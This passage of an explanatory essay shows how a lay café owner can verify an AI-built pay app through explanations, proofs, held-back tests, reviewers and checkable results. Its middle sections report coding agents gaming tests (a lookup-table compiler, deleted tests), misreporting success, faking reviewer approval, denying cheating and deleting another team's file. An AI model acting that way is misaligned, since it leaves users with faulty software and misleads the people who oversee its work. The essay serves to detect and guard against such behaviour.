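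It is debatable whether the spending limit is a flaw, because the task asked for "reasonable ranges" and a reader might consider past spending reasonable. The other two fit Virk and Liu's observation that readers noticed mistakes in an explanation more often than omissions. The café owner could miss the privacy fault for the same reason. If the app has no rule about who may see whose wages, an accurate account of the app won't mention one, so the owner has no sentence to correct.

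Virk and Liu then tried to make the explanations easier to judge. Eighteen more people read new ones with separate steps, and for half of the tasks each step also came with two alternatives the AI could have chosen. One analysis was supposed to find the best price between $800 and $1,200, but the AI had tried only $1,000. Five of the ten original readers had caught this. Eight of nine caught it with separate steps alone, but only four of nine did with steps and alternatives. Neither difference is statistically significant in groups this small, and this was the only flaw for which the clearer layout helped substantially.

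On four of the eight tasks, readers who saw the alternatives found the most flaws, though the flaws had little to do with the alternatives. Perhaps the extra text made people think harder. Some readers found it too technical, and several would have preferred graphs or concrete figures to any description of method. One chief marketing officer complained that "we're just supposed to trust the results".

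The café owner has an advantage over these readers because she understands payroll much better than they understood statistics. But people who understand the technical material also judge it poorly. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested 86 programmers on code contracts of the kind in Lahiri's range. Each programmer saw up to ten short programs, each with a description of its purpose and an *assertion*, a rule about the program's output. They had to decide whether each assertion was right, assuming the program was. An AI had written the assertions, and about half were wrong.

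The programmers recognised 73.9% of the correct rules as correct but only 49.0% of the incorrect ones as incorrect. Their confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 in both cases. Approval by such a reader is weak evidence that a rule is correct. If 50 of 100 rules were incorrect, these programmers would approve about 37 of the correct ones and 25 or 26 of the incorrect ones, so about 41% of the rules they approved would be incorrect.

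The faulty rule they most often failed to spot was for a program that returns the items two lists share, each only once. Given the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the program should return a single 1, but the rule required two. Only 10% of those who saw this rule realised it was wrong, while 92% of those who saw a correct rule for the same program approved it.

Most of the rules came with a comment explaining them in English. Kaufman and colleagues predicted that comments would help, but they brought no overall improvement, even when they matched the rule exactly. When comments left out one of the rule's requirements, accuracy was 54.3%, significantly lower than with exact comments. Yet people who read these incomplete comments were significantly more confident (4.25 out of 5) than people who had no comment (3.99).

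Nobody has run this experiment on lay users, so it isn't clear how they would do. The owner would see only the English, so a vague sentence could mislead her more than it misled people who could also read the rule. But she would be comparing the account with her own wishes instead of with a stranger's description of a puzzle. More experienced programmers did no better than others in the study, but all of them could read Python, so someone who can't might still do worse. The result still suggests that she shouldn't treat her feeling of having understood the account as evidence that it is right.

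Ten other programmers thought aloud while judging rules. Of their 50 answers, 11 were wrong, and in seven of those they had relied at least partly on intuition. When they believed a rule was wrong, they usually worked through an example that broke it. The owner can do this without code by asking for a worked payslip beside every rule. She would object to "Hours above the standard allowance earn the higher rate" as soon as she saw that it pays £528 for four ten-hour days, even though the rule sounds fine on its own.

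She can also test how well she catches errors in the account by planting some, as she did with her other checks. Another agent alters five lines in a copy of the account and deletes five others. If she spots four of the alterations but only one of the deletions, she knows that her approval is weak evidence that nothing is missing.

### Verifiable literate programming

A complete account of even a modest app would be long and dull, and the owner would probably start skimming. Yuan and colleagues designed a system that shows readers only the lines most likely to be wrong. They call it *verifiable literate programming*, after the computer scientist Donald Knuth's idea that programmers should write programs for people to read. It works as follows:

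1. An AI writes a program in the language Python from the user's request, along with assertions about what the program should do.
2. Fixed rules translate the program into restricted English, with a grammar designed so that each sentence has only one meaning.
3. An AI links each part of the request to the lines that carry it out. It looks for lines that conflict with the request, parts of the request that no line carries out, and lines that nothing in the request calls for.
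4. The system shows the user each suspicious line with its surroundings and a question. The user accepts the suggested correction, keeps the line, or explains what she meant.
5. The AI changes the code, the system translates it again, and the process repeats until the user has approved the account.
6. An AI checks that the program uses ready-made functions properly, and a tool called a *bounded model checker* searches for inputs that break the assertions. If either finds a problem, the AI tries to repair it.

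In the café's app, one translated line might be "If day_hours > 8, add day_hours − 8 to overtime_hours". The owner mentioned 40 hours a week in her request, so the system would ask whether overtime should depend on the day or the week. She could answer that immediately, though she might have overlooked the line if it had appeared on page nine.

A bounded model checker covers more than a test of one particular week. It treats the hours as unknowns and follows the possible routes through the program, up to a set limit. If the limit is ten shifts a week, the checker might find a week that breaks a rule and show it to the owner. If it explores everything up to the limit and finds no such week, the rule holds for weeks of up to ten shifts, but the owner still doesn't know whether it holds for weeks with more shifts.

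An AI writes part of the translation. Ready-made functions often have names that mean nothing to a lay reader, so the AI describes what each one does in a short phrase. Yuan and colleagues did not separately measure how faithful the finished accounts are, arguing that fixed rules guarantee most of the translation. Those rules make the account much more trustworthy than a free-form summary, but the owner would still have to trust the AI's descriptions.

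The system raised the share of programs that passed all their tests from 28.7–73.2% to 65.4–93.5%, depending on the AI model and the kind of task, across 1,140 general programming tasks and 30 finance tasks. However, the "users" in this experiment were AI models that could see the reference solution. They could respond only to what the system asked, but they always knew what the program was supposed to do. The gains show that the system asks useful questions, but the experiment didn't test how well people answer them.

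Yuan and colleagues also tested the new system with eight people, four of whom had little programming experience, on eight tasks that the AI had failed at first. Each person used the new system for two tasks and rival methods for the others, which gave 16 attempts with the new system, eight of them by the less experienced people. The success rate with the new system was between the rates that simulated users had achieved with the two AI models. Participants also rated the system highest for finding problems, understanding the code and confidence in using it. These results are encouraging, but eight attempts are too few to estimate how often a lay user would give a wrong answer, and confidence misled the programmers in Kaufman and colleagues' study.

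The number of questions could also become a problem. With GPT-5.4, the system asked roughly nine questions per general task but 86 per finance task. An owner facing 86 questions might well start accepting every suggestion.

Many of the remaining failures on the general tasks involved requirements missing from the request. One task's tests required the program to keep its records with a particular tool, but nothing in the request called for it, so the system had no reason to ask. It might fail to ask about privacy at the café for the same reason.

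### Pointing at the screen

Instead of reading an account of the code, the owner could state rules about the screens she already knows. *FlowCheck* (Vir, Chilton and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the user selects buttons, boxes and stored data in the running app and specifies how one should affect another. For example, pressing *Save* must store the shift and update the week's total. The system checks each rule by searching the code, without running the app, and the same rule and code always give the same result.

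FlowCheck caught all 30 faults that the researchers had planted in four web apps, with no false alarms. The best general-purpose AI model found 26. But the researchers had planted faults of a kind that the rules could express. When they studied 23 naturally occurring failures in apps by three AI builders, the rules could fully express only 11. The reported results also rely on rules written by AI agents, so they don't show how well lay users would choose their own rules.

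A machine can also recheck written rules after every update, even if there are fifty of them, whereas the owner would be unlikely to reread a whole account each time the agent changed a button. In one of the apps, a workshop speaker could occupy only one time slot. After a later request to allow several speakers in each slot, all three AI builders dropped that rule.

### What a proof adds

A *formal proof* can show that a program obeys a rule for every input in a stated range. The owner needn't understand the proof or trust the AI that wrote it, because a small program called a *proof checker* confirms each step. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) points out that it doesn't matter if an AI writes nonsense, since the checker will reject it and make the AI try again.

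Proofs about real software used to take years of expert work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a collaboration with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in their compiled code, the instructions a processor runs.

The project began with *fuzz tests*, which programmers had already written to feed the libraries random data and watch for crashes. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), software converted these tests into formal specifications, and Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes would cause a failure. No computer could try every such input. While working on the proofs, Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed.

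EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) lists the limits of the guarantee. The proofs cover 239 ways into the libraries and assume a model of Linux running on RISC-V, a processor design less common than the x86 chips in most PCs. They show that the program finishes normally, without crashing, misusing memory or failing one of its own assertions. A week later, Leip's *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (2026) reported a proof covering a complete Linux program on x86.

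This guarantee is valuable for a library that opens files from strangers, because attackers exploit memory errors. It would do little for the café, since an app can show −£50 for everyone without crashing. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of the zlib compression software conforms to its published standard, a result closer to what the owner needs. Engineers had specified the format exactly, decades before anyone attempted the proof, but the café has no such document until the owner approves one.

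### Proving the wrong rule

Tolmach and Klaus warn that a valid proof doesn't show that the formal model matches the code or that the specification matches what people intended. Anthropic and Theorem worked directly on compiled code, which removes most of the doubt about whether the model matches the code but doesn't show that the specification is what people wanted.

In one small mathematical example, someone claims that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The right answer is 45, because 3ˣ⁺² is nine times 3ˣ. An AI system translated the false claim into formal language but specified that *x* was a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and in logic an "if–then" statement with an impossible condition counts as true whatever it concludes, so the translated claim was provable even though the original was false.

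An agent could do something similar at the café without intending to deceive. It tries to prove that the app counts every hour of every shift, but fails because the app drops the hours after midnight. It then writes a valid proof that the app counts every hour "of every shift that starts and ends on the same day", which leaves the fault in place. Tolmach and Klaus point out that an agent rewarded for completing proofs has an incentive to weaken the statement rather than find the bug. The owner should read the conditions in a proved rule as carefully as its conclusion, and ask for an example of a shift that the rule leaves out.

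Unfaithful translations are common. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study in which an agent translated graduate-level mathematics into formal statements. The computer accepted 89.5% of the statements as well formed, but only 60.5% meant what the original did. In another study, AI judges missed a quarter of the failures in program specifications.

*Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) concludes that formalizing a request "only relocates the trust problem" from the code to the specification. Choosing the most common of many AI translations doesn't solve this problem. In one of the paper's examples, eight of 30 attempts shared the same error and only five were correct. The paper proposes having an AI write the specification separately in two formal languages and accepting it only if a solver (a program that reasons about logic) proves the two versions equivalent.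 This should catch slips that occur in only one language, but not a misreading that the AI repeats in both.

Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about these methods but notes that people use "formally verified" to mean many different things. If an agent uses the phrase about the café's app, the owner should ask for the exact rule it proved, in a sentence she can approve or reject. For example, a proof that "no worker can open a page that shows another worker's pay" would establish that rule, which sixty refused attempts in a browser could not do, but it would not cover a monthly wage summary that the app emails to all the staff.

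## Who wrote the checks

When the agent finishes the pay app, it will probably report that all its tests pass. But the agent wrote the tests as well as the app, and a seriously faulty app could pass them all. So even 42 passing tests are not necessarily better evidence than the handful of weeks the owner has tried herself.

The agent may have misunderstood her request. If it assumed that overtime starts after eight hours in a day, it would write code that pays £528 for four ten-hour days and a test that expects £528. The test would pass because it contains the same mistake as the code.

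The agent may instead have copied the expected figures from the app. It sees £24 for a shift from 22:00 to 02:00 and writes a test that requires £24. That test cannot fail until an update changes the pay for that shift. An agent can also get a clean result by removing a test. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) describes an agent that had to update a set of tests, deleted one it couldn't get to work, and reported that it had converted the tests. The owner can ask how many tests there were before and after each update, and what happened to any that are missing.

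A non-expert who supplies the tests herself isn't fully protected, because the agent can fit the app to them. Suppose she asks for an app that calculates weekly wages and gives three examples: five nine-hour days pay £570, four ten-hour days pay £480, and six eight-hour days pay £624. The agent writes an app that stores the wages for those three weeks and multiplies the hours by £12 for any other week. All her examples pass, although the app has no overtime rule.

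She can find this app's error by entering a 46-hour week that the agent has never seen. The correct pay is £588, but the app shows £552. A new 35-hour week would not reveal the error, because £420 is right with or without an overtime rule.

| What went wrong | Why every test passes | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent misread the request | The app and the tests share a mistake | An answer the owner worked out |
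| The agent fitted the tests to the app | The expected figures came from the app | An answer she worked out before seeing the app's |
| The agent fitted the app to the tests | The app handles the tested weeks and little else | An answer she worked out for a week the agent hasn't seen |

### Tests the builder has not seen

A *held-back test* is one that the builder never sees. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, used such tests to measure how far visible tests overstate the quality of AI-written software. They gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, each with a written specification and a set of visible tests that mostly tried one feature at a time. The held-back tests combined the same features and added no new requirements. For each finished program, they calculated

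gap = share of visible tests passed − share of held-back tests passed.

The worst programs closely resembled the café's list of three weeks. One agent had to write a compiler for the programming language C. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table, and wrote a "compiler" that looked them up. This passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-back ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-back ones. The system running the agent chose between attempts by their scores on the visible tests, so it kept the table and discarded the real compiler.

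Deliberate tricks like this were rare. More often, an agent built features that worked separately but not together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-back ones. Zhao and colleagues count every such gap between visible and held-back scores as *reward hacking*, the usual term for satisfying a task's checks while defeating its purpose. That seems too broad, because combining features is harder than building them one at a time, and an honest builder could fail at it too. But the database's perfect visible score would mislead someone deciding whether to rely on it just as much if the failure were honest.

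Larger programs tended to have larger gaps. The largest gap was 21 percentage points on tasks that needed fewer than 10,000 lines of code, and 100 points on tasks that needed more than 25,000. A pay app for eight people is small, which is mildly reassuring, but size explained only a modest part of the variation.

A few held-back tests are enough if failures are common. The lookup-table compiler failed every held-back test, so one would have exposed it. Three random held-back tests would have had a 96% chance of exposing the database. The owner needs 14 fresh overtime weeks, chosen at random, to have a 95% chance of exposing an app that gets one overtime week in five wrong.

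She could work out the pay for 20 such weeks, put six in her request and keep the other 14 on paper, because the agent might read them if they were in a folder it can open. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) leaves the solution and the held-back tests in such a folder and records whether agents look at them, under instructions that range from no warning to an explicit ban.

When a held-back week fails, the owner can first describe the fault to the agent in general terms, such as "some weeks over 40 hours are paid too little", and keep the example for checking the repair. If she gives the agent the week and the right answer, it could add them to its list, and the example would no longer be a fresh test. If the agent can't find the fault from the description, she can hand over the example and work out a new one. Property-based testing supplies fresh inputs with less work, but somebody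 other than the builder should control which weeks it generates.

A fresh example matters most when a figure came out right only after many attempts. In an earlier experiment, Zhao and colleagues had agents try repeatedly to make programs run faster. The rate of apparent success exceeded the rate of real success by 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps and by 57.8 after 100.

Giving the agent more of the tests has mixed results. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on one database task but rose by 25 points on the C compiler.

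Held-back tests also need to cover kinds of input that the builder's tests left out. Zhao and colleagues examined another C compiler, which Claude had built under continuous human supervision. It passed a well-known collection of more than 900 test programs, but only 83.3% of the held-back tests, against 97.8% of the visible ones. Nearly all of the difference came from invalid programs that the compiler accepted when it should have rejected them. The collection had tested only whether valid programs gave correct results. The café owner would make the same omission if she entered only sensible shifts, so she should also try a shift on 31 February and two overlapping shifts for Ben, and see whether the app rejects them.

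### How often coding agents cheat

In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports the share of runs in which agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives rates for 20 models, from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs.

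The choice of builder therefore matters a great deal, but small differences in the ranking don't. Faisal gives a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, presumably the 95% confidence interval. "Cheating" also covers more than fitting software to tests. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up shared storage deleted a file that another team was still using. So a café owner can't read the 4.1% as the chance that an agent will write her a list of wages instead of an overtime rule.

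How often agents cheat depends heavily on the situation. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 33% cheated in the first round. The owner would tell her agent much the same by writing "the app is finished when these three examples work". *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted shortcuts in data-analysis tasks, and seven leading agents cheated in 57.1% of runs. Instructions that stressed valid results lowered this by only 6.2 percentage points, and agents often submitted shortcuts they had recognised as invalid.

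Agents have fewer such incentives in real work. Zhang found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions. But the risk accumulates over the life of an app. If the pay app takes 20 sessions to build and maintain, and each carries an independent 2% risk, the chance of at least one seriously misleading report is about 33%.

Asking the agent whether it cheated is not a reliable check. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that disavowed cheating when asked about it but still cheated on their tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. AISI uses the word "cheating" without necessarily implying an intent to deceive.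 The owner doesn't need to know whether the agent meant to deceive, because running the software on a fresh 46-hour week exposes the missing overtime rule either way.

### Programs that win approval

Developers train many models by *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts a task repeatedly and training strengthens the behavior that earned high scores. NIST, the US standards agency, notes that developers must design the training tasks carefully, or models may learn unintended ways of scoring well. If the score reflects what people approve of, a model can learn to produce work that looks right, whether or not it is.

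Wen, Zhong and colleagues showed this happening with programs in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They first found that people judging a program typically wrote two or three simple tests. They then trained a small model with a reward for passing the two simplest tests available for each problem. Finally, ten students with Python experience judged programs the model had written before and after this training. The students had ten minutes for each program, could run it on their own inputs, and earned more for correct judgements.

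After the training, the students approved 14.3 percentage points more of the programs, although the share that were correct had barely changed. Their judgements were wrong 45.7% of the time, up from 31.3%, and little better than guessing. On problems the model got wrong both before and after training, they accepted 18.3 percentage points more of the faulty programs. The new programs contained fewer of the mistakes people usually look for and were harder to read. The students' simple tests were also much less likely to expose a faulty program, because training had favoured programs that pass simple tests.

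These percentages are dated. The model was tiny by current standards, and the reward only imitated human judgement. Much of the later research studies agents that game automated checks. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks with natural shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. Zhao and colleagues cite its finding that reinforcement learning raised the rate of cheating from 0.6% to 13.9%. Researchers have much less data on how easily today's models win a lay user's approval for a faulty app. The café owner can allow for this risk by including tests that few people would think of, since training is less likely to have favoured apps that pass them.

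### Leaving the code unread

Roy accepts tests in place of reading the code only if they check real outcomes that the builder cannot fake. One of the two systems in that project trades digital currencies. Its most demanding tests make a trade on a copy of the real network and compare the account balances before and after. At the café, the nearest equivalent would be to compare the money that reaches Ben's bank account with the wage the owner worked out from the rota.

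The feature that failed completely while 38 tests passed shows why Roy insists on outcomes. It was a service for trying out trading strategies on past data. The tests covered how it received and tracked jobs, but nobody had started the service and sent it a job. The agent had never connected the data, so every real job failed immediately.

Roy's remedy is a procedure that a lay user could copy:

1. The builder writes a card listing exact steps for a user to follow and the exact result of each. At least one step must try a bad input that the software should reject.
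2. A fresh AI agent, which has seen neither the code nor the builder's conversation, follows the card. Roy uses the weakest model available, because a stronger one might work around gaps in the instructions.
3. The builder checks that the fresh agent has supplied the output of every step and has not altered the product.

A waiter could run the checks instead of the fresh agent. These checks would quickly expose a button that does nothing, but they would miss a misunderstanding by the builder, because the builder also writes the expected results. If the card gives £528 for four ten-hour days and the app shows £528, the waiter will report a pass. The owner should therefore fill in the expected wages herself.

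Roy's own record shows how much depends on the tests. For about twenty rounds of development, the trading system's demonstration tests could not catch bugs because a password-like key was missing. The project's run of 16 rounds without a new bug fell within that period. A separate step looked for new bugs, so the overlap doesn't prove that any escaped. Agents combining two sets of changes also sometimes undid earlier work without warning, and a person had to notice. The trading tests never used real money.

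Roy grants that "Oracle quality is the ceiling", and advises against the method where nobody can reliably observe the right outcome. By that standard, the owner could reasonably accept the wage calculation without reading its code, since she can compare every wage with the rota. She can't check privacy this way, because if Ben looks up Anna's pay at home, no bank balance changes and nothing appears on the owner's screen.

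### What no list of tests can exclude

However many weeks the owner tests, some program would get all of them right but get another week wrong. The lookup-table compiler is a real example. The owner cannot tell such a program from a correct one by black-box testing alone, because the two differ only on untested inputs.

Even a small app has too many possible inputs to test them all. A shift can start and finish at any of the 1,440 minutes in a day, which gives about two million combinations. Five shifts give about 4 × 10³¹. A computer running a million tests a second since the Big Bang would have covered roughly one in a hundred million of them.

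The fault can also be accidental. An app might miscalculate wages only in a week that includes 29 February. Random testing can still show that such errors are rare, but only if the software behaves in tests as it does in use. If its behaviour depends on something that differs between the two, such as the date or the signed-in account, passing many tests is weak evidence of how it will behave in use. Testing with fresh inputs that closely resemble real ones reduces this risk but does not remove it. To rule out a rare error, someone has to examine the code or prove a rule about it, and the owner needs help with either.

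### Choosing a reviewer

She could ask a second AI to review the code or hire a programmer, but she can't judge the review any better than she can judge the code. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asks how a novice can reasonably choose between experts who disagree. He suggests looking at their track records, qualifications, and conflicts of interest, whether other experts independently agree with them, and how well each answers the other's arguments.

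**Track record** may be the best of these, in Goldman's view, because a novice can often check an expert's results without understanding the reasoning. Few people can calculate when an eclipse will happen, but anyone can see whether it happens on the predicted day. The owner can therefore ask a reviewer to state each fault as a prediction about the app. Instead of "the date handling is fragile", the reviewer could write "a shift from 22:00 to 02:00 will show £24", which the owner can check in a minute.

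Confirmed predictions show that a reviewer finds real faults, but not how many it misses. She can measure that by giving the reviewer the twenty faulty copies of the app that she used to test her own checks, provided it hasn't seen the list of faults. If the reviewer is a programmer, former clients can tell her something similar, especially if they later learned of faults the review had missed.

Published results for AI reviewers are mixed. Zhao and colleagues cite a collection of 517 recorded sessions covering 54 kinds of cheating, where GPT-5.2 detected only 63% of the cheating. If a reviewer caught 63% of seriously faulty apps and never rejected a sound one, its approval would lower a 50% chance of a serious defect to 27%. *EvilGenie* (2025) found that an AI judge detected clear-cut test gaming well and that held-back tests added little. This is consistent with the *SpecBench* results,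 because a list of wages where there should be an overtime rule is obvious to anyone who reads the code, while two features that fail only in combination may each look fine.

In Roy's second system, which produces reports on financial markets, a panel of three AI models had to spot planted errors. The panel caught only zero to two errors per round of one type, such as information that was true but out of date, and it did not improve. Roy then wrote fixed rules based on the errors the panel had missed, and the system caught all such errors from then on. That perfect score may itself be a case of fitting software to its tests, since Roy based the rules on the same kinds of planted error that they later caught.

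An AI reviewer's reports are more reliable once someone has tested them on the running app, as Deng and colleagues did in their security audit.

A second approval adds less when the reviewers tend to miss the same faults. Goldman points out that if one expert accepts whatever another believes, their agreement is no better than one opinion. Suppose two reviewers each catch 63% of seriously faulty apps. Approval by the first lowers the chance of a serious defect from 50% to 27%. Approval by the second lowers it to 12% if their misses are independent, but leaves it at 27% if the second always misses what the first misses.

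The owner should therefore give the second AI her request and the code, but not the builder's tests or its explanation of why the app is right. A model from another company is a sensible choice, though it may still share some of the builder's mistakes. Asking the builder to review itself is a poor substitute. Zhao and colleagues had models check their own work for signs of gaming whenever their scores improved. This cut the rate of gaming from 78.5% to 59.1% on one set of tasks, but on another the rate rose from 44.1% to 64.8%.

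She also needs to see the review itself, because in some of the sessions Zhang studied, coding agents falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work. Even a visible rejection may not prevent cheating. When Vaid showed agents a teammate's cheat that an AI reviewer had rejected, 34% still cheated. If a reviewer finds that the pay app looks up wages in a list instead of calculating them, the owner might have a new agent write the calculation from her request, without showing it the old code, and then test it on new weeks.

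Interests are easier to see in people. A programmer who hopes to be paid for rebuilding the app has a reason to find it hopeless, and one who recommended the AI builder has a reason to find it sound. The owner can pay a fixed fee for the review and say beforehand that somebody else will do the repairs. The company that sells the builder may also sell the AI reviewer, and it gains if the owner keeps using both. Published ratings raise the same concern. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, but according to Faisal it pays for its public ones itself, under a written policy on conflicts of interest. Such an interest doesn't show that a rating is wrong, but it is a reason to look for other ratings.

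The owner can learn from **how the reviewer and builder answer each other**, even when the subject is technical. Suppose the reviewer reports that Ben can see Anna's wages by changing a number in the web address, and the builder replies that the page requires a password. The owner can tell that the reply doesn't address the problem, because Ben has a password.

Goldman warns that a quick, polished reply may reflect skill in debate more than knowledge, and experimental evidence supports this warning for AI systems. Wen and colleagues also trained a model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers. Training did not improve its ability to choose the right answer, but it learned to defend wrong ones with selective or invented evidence. In one version of the experiment, people accepted 65.1% of its wrong answers, up from 41.0% before training. When the builder and the reviewer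 disagree about Anna's wages, the owner should stop reading their arguments, sign in as Ben on a test copy, and change the number.

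## Checking each result and limiting the damage

Signing in as Ben on a test copy checks only one thing about one page. The owner may never be sure that the whole app is right, but to pay her staff on Friday she only needs this week's eight payslips to be right. She can look at each result before relying on it, whereas accepting the whole program means relying on results it has not produced yet. If she can easily check each result, she can use an app that she would not otherwise accept.

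### Results that are easy to check

Some answers are much easier to check than to find. Suppose the app shares out £413.40 of tips over 212 hours of work and shows a rate of £1.95 an hour. The owner multiplies 212 by £1.95 and gets £413.40, so the rate is right. She has learned nothing about how the app divides, and it might get next week's tips wrong, but she can check those the same way.

*Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) argues that programs for complex tasks should always let users check each answer. A *certifying algorithm* returns its answer with a *witness*, extra information that makes the answer easy to confirm. The user, or a small program called a *checker*, accepts the answer only if the witness proves it is right for the given input.

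Suppose the owner asks whether she can split her staff into two teams so that nobody shares a team with someone they have fallen out with. A bare yes or no would be hard to trust. If the answer is yes, the witness is the two lists of names, and she checks that each pair who have fallen out are on different teams. If the answer is no, the witness might be that Anna has fallen out with Ben, Ben with Carla, and Carla with Anna. Two of the three would have to share a team, so no split works. The same is true of any ring of quarrels with an odd number of people.

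A program can find whichever witness exists in three steps:

1. It puts one person in the first team, everyone they have fallen out with in the second, everyone those people have fallen out with in the first, and so on, starting again with anyone left over.
2. It looks for a quarrel within a team. If there is none, it returns the two teams.
3. Otherwise, it traces the quarrels back from both people until the two trails meet. The people on the trails form an odd ring.

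The owner only needs to see that this odd ring rules out a split. She does not need to know these steps, or why every impossible case contains such a ring. Mehlhorn points out in a set of slides, also titled *Certifying Algorithms*, that a builder could even keep the program secret and publish only the checker. A lay user would lose very little, since she can't read the program anyway.

If a program returns no witness, a user can sometimes check its answer by running the program on further inputs. Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan developed this approach in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (1995). Their checker receives an input and the program's answer, and may run the program again on inputs it selects. It must almost always accept the answer if the program is right on every input, and almost always report a bug if the answer is wrong. If the answer is right but the program is wrong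 on some other input, the checker may do either.

The owner could use the same idea to test a barista who claims that two coffees taste different, even if she can't taste the difference herself. She tosses a coin to decide which coffee to pour, hides the result, and asks the barista which one she poured. If the coffees are identical, the barista can only guess, and has less than one chance in a thousand of being right ten times in a row. Blum and Kannan's checker works in much the same way to test a program that reports that two networks are different rather than two drawings of the same network.

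Finding the cheapest rota has no easy witness. Suppose next week has 40 eight-hour shifts. At £12 an hour these cost at least £3,840, so a rota at that price must be the cheapest. If the app proposes one at £3,900, the owner can work out that it includes ten hours of overtime, but the rota doesn't show whether another arrangement would have avoided them. McConnell and colleagues show that every program that makes no random choices can in theory supply a witness, but their general method requires a proof that the program is correct, which the user lacks. Mehlhorn adds that the theory does not extend to Monte Carlo programs, which use random choices and may occasionally give a wrong answer.

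Checkers can have faults too. *Does Your Result Checker Really Check?* (2004) reports an examination of checkers from LEDA, a commercial library of algorithms, that found a logic error in one case. A check can also be sound but weak. *Casting out nines*, an old check on multiplication, adds up the digits of each number until one digit is left. For the tips, 212 reduces to 5 and 195 reduces to 6. Multiplying 5 by 6 gives 30, which reduces to 3, and the total, 41,340, also reduces to 3. Most wrong totals would fail this check, but 41,430, which has two digits swapped, would pass.

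### A payslip that staff can check

A payslip that shows only "£480" is like a bare yes or no. Suppose Ben's draft payslip also lists what the app counted:

| Shift | Hours counted |
|---|---|
| Monday 09:00–17:00 | 8 |
| Tuesday 09:00–17:00 | 8 |
| Thursday 10:00–18:00 | 8 |
| Friday 18:00–02:00 | 6 |
| Saturday 12:00–22:00 | 10 |
| **Total: 40 hours at £12** | **£480** |

Ben remembers getting home at half past two, so he will probably question the Friday line. He worked 42 hours and should get £516. The £480 total alone would not have alerted him, because that is normal pay for a full week.

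The list proves only that the app added up correctly from the hours it counted. Ben has to check those hours from memory, so he should get the payslip while the week is still fresh. If the owner sends out drafts on Monday and pays on Friday, her staff can find most errors in their hours before the money goes out.

When eight people each check their own pay, only those affected by a mistake have a chance to spot it. Suppose each person independently has an even chance of spotting a mistake on their own payslip. The chance that nobody spots it is 1 in 256 if it affects everyone, but 1 in 2 if it affects only Ben.

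Staff also have less reason to report a mistake in their favour. If the app pays overtime by the day, someone who works four ten-hour days gains £48 and may say nothing. The owner therefore needs some checks of her own, and totals are quick:

- She compares the app's total hours for the week with the rota's. If the rota has 320 and the app has 318, two hours are missing.
- She looks for overtime on the payslip of anyone who worked 40 hours or less. There should be none.
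- She compares the sum of the payslips with the money that left the bank. This reveals a wage that the app paid twice, forgot, or sent to someone who has left. It does not reveal a wrong wage, because the bank pays whatever the app calculated.

If the app moves two of Anna's hours to Ben, the total still matches the rota, but Anna's payslip is wrong and she has good reason to complain.

These checks catch some faults late. Hours filed under the wrong month, for example, may not be noticed until the annual summary. The checks never catch a leak, because a leak doesn't change any of the figures that she and her staff compare.

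### Limiting what a fault can cost

Suppose a fault in the app would underpay the café's staff by a total of £100 a week. If nobody notices for a year, the staff lose £5,200. If someone spots it in Monday's drafts, the owner spends an hour fixing it. She might reasonably use an app with a 10% chance of such a fault if it would be caught in the drafts, but not if it would go unnoticed for a year. The FDA reasons the same way about the inspector who would catch a mix-up of materials.

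She can extend the app's use in steps. At first the app only drafts the wages, and she still pays from her spreadsheet. Later she pays from the app's figures after checking the totals. Eventually she can let it make the payments if she wants to.

As long as the app only drafts wages, it needs to read the rota but not change it. A programmer or an agent can give it *read-only access*, so that a fault in the app cannot damage the records that would reveal the fault. This restriction should be set where the rota is stored, because an instruction inside the app not to change the rota could itself be faulty.

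The owner can cap spending without technical help by having the app pay wages from a separate account with no overdraft, in which she keeps £4,300. If the app paid £18 an hour for all 320 hours, it would need £5,760, so some payments would fail and she would soon hear about it. In a week when the correct wages are £3,840, she can overpay by at most £460. The cap would not stop a single £48 overpayment or help a worker who is paid too little.

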